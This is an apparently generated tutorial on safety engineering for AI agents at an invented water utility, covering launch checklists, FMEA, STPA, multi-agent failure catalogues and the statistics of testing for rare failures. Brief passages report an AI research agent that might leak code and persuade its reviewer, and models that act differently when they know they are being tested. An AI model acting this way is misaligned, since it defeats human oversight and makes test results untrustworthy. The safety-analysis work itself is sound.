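Google has used a checklist for launches since at least 2005. It defines a launch as any new code that makes a visible change to an application, and has sometimes had 70 launches in a week. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes how the checklist developed. Each question on the checklist leads to an action. For example, if a team's product stores data permanently, the team must set up backups, and the checklist links to the instructions.

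Experienced engineers volunteered to write the first version of Google's launch checklist, and within two years its requirements had grown long and complex. At one point, adding a question required a vice-president's approval. Google later replaced that approval with two rules. Whoever proposes a question must show that it matters, ideally by pointing to a past launch disaster, and every instruction must be concrete and practical for developers. Someone also reviews the whole list once or twice a year to find obsolete items.

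Google shortened the list in two other ways. It built shared software for common problems, so one line naming the system to use could replace long sections on limiting how many requests a user may send. It also gave low-risk launches an almost trivial list. A launch could qualify if it involved no new server programs and increased traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, 30% of reviews qualified. *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) reports that the team later turned the list into an automated self-service tool.

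Google doesn't say how many failures the list prevented, and admits that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small service had become "a legend". Still, a company of five can adopt the two rules for new questions at no cost. Under those rules, the near miss with the two pumps would justify adding a question about station names, but a vague worry about "data quality" would not.

The company should reserve its short checklist for releases that leave the agent's powers, and people's reliance on it, unchanged. It should not copy Google's test for low risk, which looked at traffic and new programs because Google worried mainly about overloaded servers. The tool that lets an agent change pump settings might add neither, so it could pass as low risk.

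### Checklists for machine learning

Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, wrote a checklist for machine-learning systems at Google that also produces a grade. It has 28 tests, seven in each of four areas: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for a test that it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically and repeatedly. It adds up the points in each area, and its score is the lowest of the four totals:

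$$\text{Score} = \min(\text{data},\ \text{model},\ \text{infrastructure},\ \text{monitoring})$$

A team with totals of 6, 5, 5 and 1 therefore scores 1. It can't make up for poor monitoring with more tests of its data. Little's complexity formula and Canada's impact score lack this protection.

Many of the 28 tests sound obvious, but when Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen Google teams, no single test was used by more than 80% of them. One test checks for an automated system that inspects each new model and can block it before it reaches users.

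The list predates the current generation of AI agents and suits teams that train their own models on a steady flow of new data. If the water company buys access to a language model, it cannot check whether the training is reproducible. But it can apply the same scoring rule to areas of its own, such as the agents' instructions, their tools, the connections between agents, and human oversight. The score would count the tests the company runs, regardless of their quality.

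Google's engineers wrote their lists for systems they knew well, but a list from outside may not fit the work. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners because they expected practitioners to misuse a list that ignored their needs (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). The practitioners thought a checklist could turn improvised fairness work into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who raise concerns on their own. They also expected its effect to depend on the organisation's culture. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether the list made any product fairer, so it is much weaker evidence than the surgical studies.

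A general checklist still needs adapting. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, studies how practitioners fitted the fairness checklist to their own products, and treats this as work that takes time and effort. The water company should expect similar work if it downloads a checklist for AI agents. For example, a question about "human oversight" is of little use until somebody replaces it with one about the planner who opens the tickets.

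### What to add as the system grows

Answers need stronger evidence as criticality rises. At stage A, one sentence of evidence for each answer is enough. At stage C, each answer should link to something that software recorded at the time, such as a test result with its date and version number. The Copenhagen videos show how far a record can differ from events when the people doing the work fill it in themselves.

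A critical system also needs a second person to check the answers, though that person will not catch every error. In an experiment during 120 operations on children, the surgeon deliberately gave one wrong detail, such as the side of the body, while the team went through its checks. Somebody on the team reported the error in only 65 of the operations. Anaesthesiologists made most of those reports, while trainee doctors made 6% and medical students 1%. The company's second checker should therefore open the evidence and write down an answer before seeing the first engineer's, and should not be the most junior person on the team.

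That checker also needs the authority to stop a release. Google's launch engineers can refuse to sign off, and they belong to the department responsible for reliability rather than to the team that wants to launch. In a company of five, the person who approves a release may also have promised the customer a delivery date, so at stage C an engineer at the utility should have the power to refuse the release.

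A more complex system needs different additions. At stage B, each of the three agents has its own instructions and tools, so each needs its own short list. Five questions per agent make 15 for every release, and people will stop reading them carefully if they have to answer them all by hand. Software can check most of the answers, including version numbers, permissions and test results, and block the release if one is wrong. Engineers can then spend their time on the questions that need judgement.

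Separate checklists for each component can miss errors in what one component passes to another. One engineer may confirm that the alarm agent reports "Pump 3" correctly, and another that the work-order agent opens an order for whatever pump it receives. The crew can still go to the wrong station if more than one station has a Pump 3. One named engineer should be responsible for the connections and check what each agent passes to the next. Google's launch engineers have a similar role because a complicated launch can involve more than half a dozen teams.

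The company's second question, about what the agent can read and change, could develop like this:

| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the agent read and change, and does the task need all of it? | The same for each agent. Which actions can one agent cause through another? | The same. Which pumps can the agents change, within what limits, and what happens if they try to exceed them? |
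| Evidence | One sentence: "Read-only account; it tried to close a ticket on Monday and the database refused." | An automatic comparison of each agent's permissions with the agreed list, plus a test order traced from alarm to crew | Links to dated tests on this exact version, including attempts to exceed every limit |
| Who answers | Any engineer | The engineer for each agent, and the owner of the connections | The same people, then an engineer at the utility who had no part in the work |
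| What stops a release | The team's own judgement | A mismatch in the permissions, or an objection from the owner of the connections | The same, or a refusal by the utility's engineer, which the company cannot overrule |

Only stage C needs everything in the right-hand column. If the company required outside approval for each change to the ticket summariser, its engineers would soon learn to get around the rule, and they would keep that habit when they worked on the pumps.

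### Failures that no checklist contains

Good answers to all five questions would not have prevented the near miss of 14 October. Nobody at the company knew about the repeated pump numbers, so nobody could have written a question about them. People write checklist items for failures they have seen or imagined. Google's preference for questions that come from past disasters keeps its list short, but it also makes the list less likely to cover new kinds of failure.

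The problem is greatest when a product moves into a new field. Google could fix a fault in its email service within hours by sending new code to people's browsers, but it couldn't do that with software on phones. Before launching Android, its launch engineers had to ask mobile specialists which of the old checklist questions still applied and which new ones they needed. The water company will face a similar change at stage C, because its first checklist relies on a planner who can ignore a bad summary, whereas a pump will follow a bad setting.

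An open question can help a little. The surgical checklist has one, which prompts the surgeon to tell the team about any critical or unexpected steps. The company could add "What is new in this release that no other question covers?" This might lead a quiet engineer to mention a doubt, but the team can only report what it already knows or suspects.

Checklists also depend on agreement about what people should do. The surgical items had strong research behind them, and PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, warns that checklists may not succeed in areas where experts haven't yet determined the best practice. Using AI agents to control water pumps is one of those areas. To learn about the repeated pump numbers before 14 October, the company would have had to run the agent on tickets from several stations at once, or have someone spend a morning with the shift supervisor.

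## Finding failures: from single components to whole systems

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team examines its system one part or step at a time, which suits a simple tool such as a ticket summariser. When several agents share the work, more failures come from interactions between the parts, and engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find those.

### FMEA for the ticket summariser

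In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to text-to-image software. For the FMEA, they listed the functions of the system or the steps of a process. For each one, they recorded the failure modes, the effect and cause of each failure, and the existing check that might catch it. A full FMEA then adds three scores from 1 to 10: severity (S) for how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) for how likely the failure is, and detection (D) for how likely the check is to miss it.

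Rismani and colleagues sorted failures into types that can also help teams look for them. A function can fail completely, work only in part, do too much, or do something unintended. The hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses might have found them by considering what happens if a step never takes place. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists 15 failure modes to check for in programs built on language models, in three groups: errors in the model's reasoning, problems with its input and context, and faults in the surrounding system, such as wrong tool calls.

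At stage A the invented company's agent has three steps: it fetches the tickets, writes the summary and sends it. Part of the analysis could look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent merges tickets about two pumps | Planner cancels a repair that a pump needed | Pump numbers repeat | Planner opens the ticket before cancelling | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |
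| Database returns only the first 100 tickets | Planner never learns of the rest | Default limit in the database software | None | 6 | 3 | 9 | 162 |
| Database returns last week's tickets | Crews visit pumps that already work | Nightly copy failed | Summary states the date of the tickets | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Agent marks routine jobs as urgent | Planner opens a few extra tickets | Vague instructions | Planner notices on reading the ticket | 3 | 8 | 4 | 96 |
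| Summary arrives late | Planner starts the day without it | Slow mail server | Planner phones the company | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

The first row comes from the near miss of 14 October. The second is a better example of what FMEA can find without relying on luck. Nobody has complained about missing tickets because nobody can see that they are missing. A simple fix is for the agent to compare the number of tickets it received with the total in the database and include both numbers in the summary.

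A longer list of failure modes is not always better. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite radiotherapy analyses that list from 52 to 409 of them. Some groups acted on only the top 5% of their list and others on all of it, probably because they had different amounts of time and staff. A small company has little time or staff, so the order of its list matters a great deal.

### Ranking failures by severity first

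Teams have traditionally multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number, then worked down from the highest:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

In the table, false urgency (96) ranks above merged tickets (84), although only merged tickets can leave a broken pump without a repair. The ranking gets worse as the gap in severity grows. A catastrophic failure that is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, while a minor one that is common and harder to detect might score 3 × 6 × 5 = 90, so the team would deal with the minor failure first.

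The fault is in multiplying the scores, which are only ranks, as *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. For example, a severity of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives 192, and so does a severity of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216, so the step from 8 to 9, at the dangerous end of the scale, counts for less than the step from 3 to 4. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also produce only 120 different products, so failures with very different effects often tie.

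Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives an example of such a tie. One failure scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another scores 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second can only annoy one. The car industry has since moved away from multiplying the scores. A manual from AIAG (2008), a US industry group, suggested that teams stop using the product of the scores as their main measure of risk. A later joint handbook with the German industry association replaced it with an "action priority", according to VDA QMC (2023), the association's quality centre. Engineers look up the priority in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

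The company can rank its failures without the industry's table. It can sort them by severity, break ties by occurrence and then detection, and require a decision on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, however unlikely it seems. This order puts the merged tickets first and false urgency fourth.

The scores are still guesses. The hospital teams in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7, while staff who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff expected about one a year. The severity scores are defensible because the teams were scoring what could happen, while the staff were reporting what did. The frequency estimates are harder to defend, though staff don't report every incident. The company should correct its occurrence scores as its incident log grows.

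### Why a longer list of parts is not enough

A system of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four components form 6 pairs and twenty form 190. The number of groups of three grows even faster, from 4 to 1,140. These figures are upper limits, because many of the combinations never interact. From four components to twenty, the number of pairs grows more than thirtyfold, but the number of rows in an FMEA grows only about fivefold. In an FMEA, the team also examines failures one at a time, so it can easily overlook two small faults that are dangerous only together.

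Long chains of steps are also less reliable than their parts. If an agent completes each of twenty steps correctly 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes all twenty about 82% of the time:

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

At 95% per step, the figure drops to 36%. Agents that use the same language model are unlikely to fail independently, which matters most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two agents check every pump setting, and each overlooks one dangerous setting in ten. If their errors are independent, one dangerous setting in a hundred gets past both. If they overlook the same settings, the second agent catches nothing the first missed, and one in ten still gets through.

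Harm can occur even when every part works as specified. Suppose the pump agent at stage C stops a pump at eight in the evening because electricity is cheaper after midnight and the tank is full enough to wait. The work-order agent has instructions to schedule maintenance for idle pumps, so it sends the night crew to replace a seal. At midnight the pump is still in pieces and can't refill the tank, which is empty by morning. Both agents followed their instructions and the crew did good work. An engineer could examine each part separately without finding a failure that explains the empty tank.

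### Catalogues of multi-agent failures

Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued failures of this kind in MAST, using more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises MAST's 14 failure modes in three groups: design faults, such as unclear roles; breakdowns between agents; and missing or inadequate checks of the result. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not remove all of these failures. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but they still can't perform a check that the system's design leaves out.

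An Australian research organisation, the Gradient Institute, published a shorter list that is easier to use in a meeting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six failure modes that can arise even when one organisation controls all the agents. They warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. Their list fits stage B:

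| Failure mode | Example at stage B |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The alarm agent misreads a sensor, and the other two order a part and a crew for a healthy pump |
| Communication failure | The alarm agent passes on "Pump 3" without the station |
| Monoculture collapse | All three agents use the same model and misread the same abbreviation |
| Conformity bias | The parts agent finds evidence against the fault but confirms the alarm agent's report anyway |
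| Deficient theory of mind (wrong assumptions about what other agents know) | The alarm agent leaves out a flooded access road because it treats the work-order agent as already informed |
| Mixed motives | The parts agent picks slow delivery to save money, while the work-order agent books crews early to save time |

Such a list helps a team think of possible failures, but it doesn't show how often each one occurs in a particular product. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that engineers cannot tell from a system's design which of the 14 MAST failures it is most likely to have. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer catalogue, covers only discussions between agents that ended in a wrong answer, so it can help explain how an error spread but can't show how often the same lapses occur in discussions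 that end in a correct answer.

Using fewer agents may be the cheapest protection. Xu and colleagues (2026), whom *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites, found that a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or outperformed several agents at much lower cost. The company should find out whether one agent could do the job before it analyses 21 pairs of components at stage B.

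### STPA for the pump controls

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA from the view that accidents in complex, software-heavy systems usually start with inadequate control rather than a broken component. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA as a technique for improving reliability and STPA as one for identifying unsafe states. The distinction matters because a pump agent can reliably follow its instructions and still empty a tank. Some causes of accidents, such as flawed assumptions and missing requirements, would not appear on a list of parts. Thomas (2020), who teaches STPA, says the method can reveal both.

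The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects. Analysts start with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders want to prevent. At stage C, these could be illness from contaminated water, a hospital without water, and a ruined pump.

The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. The company could start with three:

- H1: The pressure in a pipe is too low to keep groundwater out.
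- H2: The hospital's tank holds less than its emergency reserve.
- H3: A pump runs without water.

A hospital's water tank that is below its reserve harms nobody on a normal night, but it does harm people if a water main bursts. Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a design rule, such as "the hospital's tank must always hold its reserve".

Next, the analysts draw the control structure. It includes every controller, whether a person, a team or a program, with the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. In table form, a simplified version for stage C looks like this:

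| Controller | Controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's engineers | Both agents | Release a version, change a limit | Event logs, incident reports |
| Operator at the utility | Pump agent | Approve or reject a setting, switch the agent off | Proposed settings, alarms, tank levels |
| Pump agent | Pumps | Start, stop, change speed | Tank levels, pressure |
| Work-order agent | Pumps, through the repair crew | Take a pump out of service | Tickets, whether the pump is running |

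The table already explains the empty tank. Two agents control the same pumps, and neither receives feedback about what the other intends to do.

The analysts then take each action and work out when it would be unsafe. They consider four possibilities: the controller doesn't take the action, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Here are the results for two of the actions, with the hazard that each could cause:

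| | The pump agent stops a pump | The operator switches the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | A pump keeps running after its supply has run out (H3) | A faulty agent goes on draining the hospital's tank (H2) |
| Done when dangerous | The hospital's tank is already below its reserve (H2) | A pump is stopped at that moment, and nothing restarts it (H2) |
| Wrong time or order | The agent stops one pump before its replacement is running (H1) | The operator acts only after the pressure has fallen (H1) |
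| Wrong duration | The pump stays off while the tank falls below its reserve (H2) | The operator turns the agent on again before anyone has found the fault (H1, H2, H3) |

The second cell in the off switch's column shows that this safeguard can also cause a hazard. The company could prevent that hazard by having the switch return control to the ten-line pump script, which would restart the pump when the tank runs low.

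In the last step, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action. They trace the loop from feedback to decision to action. The pump agent might stop a pump while the hospital's tank is below its reserve because a level sensor is stuck. Its records might list a dismantled second pump as available. Its instructions might prioritize the price of electricity over the reserve. Or the agent might have sent the stop command an hour earlier, when stopping was safe, and the network delivered it late. Each scenario needs its own fix, and a better language model would not help with any of them.

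AI systems require some changes to the method. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants, an automatic insulin doser and image generators. They found that a component's role can change with how people use it. If a hospital requires its doctors to follow the warnings, the warning system in effect becomes a controller. The same happens at stage A when the planner stops opening the tickets and relies on the summary. *From Silos to Systems* also adds a type of scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use changes the system's behavior faster than its safeguards change. A company that rents its language model should therefore include the supplier among the controllers.

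### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

In a controlled experiment, 21 students found more with STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided the students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each system. The third method was fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

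| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all safety requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA and took about a quarter longer. But the shares in the first row add up to 100%, so they compare the lengths of the lists and don't measure how many requirements all three methods missed. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, so professionals might get different results.

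In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system and found a smaller difference. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. In their detailed list, 11 of the STPA hazards had no counterpart in the FMEA (their summary diagram gives nine), and eight of the FMEA hazards had none in the STPA. All eight concerned software, single components or the system in general, while two of the 11 involved interactions between components. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. A different person applied each method, so some of the differences may come from the analysts. Still, a team that replaced FMEA with STPA would probably miss some hazards, and it would certainly lose the ranking, because STPA has no step for scoring hazards.

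In the image-generation study, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues found 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text could also remove new English words. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as one team delivering its filtering requirements too late for another to use them. The researchers called their analyses illustrative and could not check most of the predicted failures because these had not happened yet.

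These studies are small, but they all found that STPA adds most where people and programs have to coordinate. None tested it on a team of AI agents that controls physical equipment.

### STPA for frontier AI, and help from AI

Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the companies building the most advanced AI models identify hazards mostly through workshops and discussions with experts. Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak its code. Starting with 18 hazards, Mylius focused on one and traced four unsafe control actions back to their causes. One cause was that the agent could persuade the person reviewing its work. Another was that staff under pressure to finish their research might delay shutting the agent down.

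Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, and recommended it as a supplement to the companies' existing tests. Mylius didn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. A workshop might have found them too, but it would be harder to show afterwards what the participants had not considered.

Mylius also expected a systematic method to be easier to scale. STPA breaks the work into small, well-defined tasks with traceable results, so language models could do more of it and leave less for scarce experts. The same applies to other systematic methods, including FMEA.

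Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that divides the work this way. For every control action, it creates a blank for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe. A language model must fill every blank with either an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. But the model also drafts the control structure. If the model leaves out the repair crew, the tool creates no blanks for the crew, and the finished list will still look complete.

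Tetteh and colleagues describe other errors typical of such tools. Models cite safety standards that don't exist or don't apply, and write rules too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Better models give better results. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 26 of its 29 safety principles, while a weaker pair recovered 15. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If an engineer spends five minutes on each, a list of 183 takes about 15 hours to review. AI help therefore moves much of the expert's work from writing to checking, which requires knowledge of the pumps.

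### What the analysis costs, and when to pay for it

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed eight developers and held workshops with 15 artists, then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of one stage of the image software, whichever method they used. A larger STPA takes much more work. In a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months. Correcting the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done the analysis earlier. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took five months of one person's work, or a twelfth of a five-person company's work for a year.

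Much of the effort in an STPA depends on the number of control actions, so the method is quick for simple systems, even very critical ones. The ten-line pump script has two actions, start and stop, which give an engineer eight possibilities to consider. The engineer would find the stuck sensor within an hour. A complex system with little power to do harm, such as the comedy writer, would take far longer to analyse, and the result would be less useful.

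At stage A the company needs only an FMEA, which two engineers and the planner could probably finish in a day or two. At stage B it should add an STPA of opening, changing and cancelling work orders, the few actions that can misdirect a crew. At stage C it should do a full STPA before it connects the agent to any pump, and keep the FMEA for the sensors, pumps and other parts. It can start the full STPA with the most important loss, losing the hospital's supply, and add the others later.

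The engineers who know a part best can do its FMEA themselves. An STPA also needs people who understand the whole system, which at stage C means at least one of the utility's operators. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues recommend starting the STPA earlier than the FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system interact is usually harder than modifying one part. If the company waits to start the STPA until the pump agent works, it may discover only then that the two agents should never have had separate control of the same pumps.

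## How much testing a given level of harm demands

An FMEA or an STPA gives the company a list of failures to test for. The rarer a failure must be, the more testing the company needs. A few hundred tests can be enough for a ticket summariser. An agent that controls a town's pumps can require hundreds of millions of hours of testing, so the company also needs protection that doesn't depend on test results.

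### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants that second probability to be so small that luck is a poor explanation for a clean record. With the usual limit of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

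The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 tests without a failure. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million. Claiming a rate below one per billion hours, the target for catastrophic failures in aircraft, takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

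These figures give 95% confidence, so an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases still has a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Cutting that chance to 1 in 100 takes about 4,600 tests.

The water company's results could look like this. The first two rates are invented, and the third is the most lenient limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

| Stage | Failure | Rate to rule out | Testing without a failure | How long it takes |
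|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A summary hides an open fault | 1 in 100 summaries | 299 summaries | Ten months of archived mornings, replayed in a day |
| B | An order sends a crew to the wrong station | 1 in 1,000 orders | 2,995 orders | 100 days at 30 orders a day, or much less with simulated tickets |
| C | A pump setting endangers the supply | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years on real pumps |

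Small batches of tests still catch common faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank runs 100 simulated conversations with a customer-service agent in under ten minutes. These tests have exposed failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But 100 runs without a failure support only the claim that the agent fails less than about 3% of the time.

### What one failure does to the claim

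Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars, give a more general formula for the confidence *C* after *N* trials with *k* failures, where *R* = 1 − *p*:

$$C = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{N!}{i!\,(N-i)!}\, R^{\,N-i}(1-R)^i$$

If one test fails, the required number of tests rises from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, so the company would need roughly 4,700 tests to support its claim of a 1 in 1,000 failure rate. If it stops at 2,995, it can claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 630.

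The tester also has to choose the number of tests before starting. If the tester plans 2,995 tests but extends the run to 4,700 after seeing one failure, an agent can pass with either no failures in 2,995 tests or one in 4,700. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to almost 8%.

The engineers usually fix the fault, and then the count starts again at zero. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. Repeating the old tests is a good way to look for such damage, but the engineers have already seen those cases, so the new claim needs fresh ones.

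### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect operation says about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the program, they derived the probability that it runs for a further time *t* after running for *t*₀ without a failure:

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer can start with a more favourable opinion of the system, but in one example, 1,000 hours of testing support a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours only if the observer more or less believed that before testing.

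A good development process is not enough to justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, which is far too high when the goal is one failure in a billion hours.

Later faults also take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini found in data from a command and control system that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

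Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. The standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

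Kalra and Paddock's estimates for self-driving cars show how the severity of a failure affects the amount of testing needed, because worse outcomes are usually rarer. They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour and used 2013 rates for American drivers as the benchmark.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
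|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 3.9 million miles, 2 months |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles, about 500 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |

Slow systems are a partial exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 1.3 years. The pump agent is also fairly slow. If it makes a decision every ten minutes, it makes 1.8 million decisions in 300,000 hours. At ten seconds per simulated decision, twenty copies could work through them in ten days. For SIL 4, the strictest level, the same twenty copies would need at least 28 years.

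Ten days is feasible, so SIL 1 looks achievable at stage C. However, that result is only as reliable as the simulator and the formula's assumptions.

### What the formula assumes about an AI system

The formula assumes that the company draws each test independently from the situations its agent will meet. This assumption matters a great deal for language models because their failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in templates for school maths problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. With one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. If the company writes 30 tickets and rewords each one 100 times, it has 3,000 tests but only 30 situations, and it could easily miss the one pump number that causes most of the errors.

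Passing a test once doesn't prove that a particular case is safe, either. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. Small changes in a request's wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

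Test conditions must also match real use. A simulator that leaves out frozen valves can't establish a failure rate for freezing weather. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) warns that gaps between simulation and reality can lead developers to underestimate risk. Unlike pumps and valves, AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes.

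The system also has to stay the same throughout testing and use. New instructions, a new tool or an update from the model's supplier makes the agent a different system, so the old test count no longer applies. A company that releases a new version every two weeks can claim only what it can test in two weeks. It should at least keep the same model version between releases where the supplier allows it.

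Finally, somebody or something has to recognise each failure. People can't read 1.8 million pump decisions, so the company will probably use a program or another language model as the judge. If the judge misses half the failures, 2,995 clean tests support a rate of only 1 in 500, and the company needs twice as many tests. If the judge wrongly reports a failure in 1 of every 100 cases, an engineer has 18,000 false alarms to review. At stage C the company can avoid much of this by having the simulator check the water levels and pressures that result from each decision.

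### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer tests

Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate how often language models produce rare failures without running millions of tests. One approach is importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The water company probably can't use this method, because it rents its model and can't access the model's internals.

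Kim and colleagues changed the inputs instead. Their program learned which values caused failures, tested those more often and corrected for the imbalance. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs. It also showed that models with more than 99.9% accuracy had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. But the experiments covered only maths templates and three fairly small models.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains another approach, splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. At stage C, the company could first estimate how often the hospital's tank falls below four metres. Starting from those cases, it could estimate how often the level then falls below three, and then below two. If each step happens one time in ten, the whole chain happens one time in 1,000. Splitting needs a measure of how close the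 system is to failing, and a water level is ideal.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. It needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. The prompts were artificially generated, and the paper cautions that its results don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

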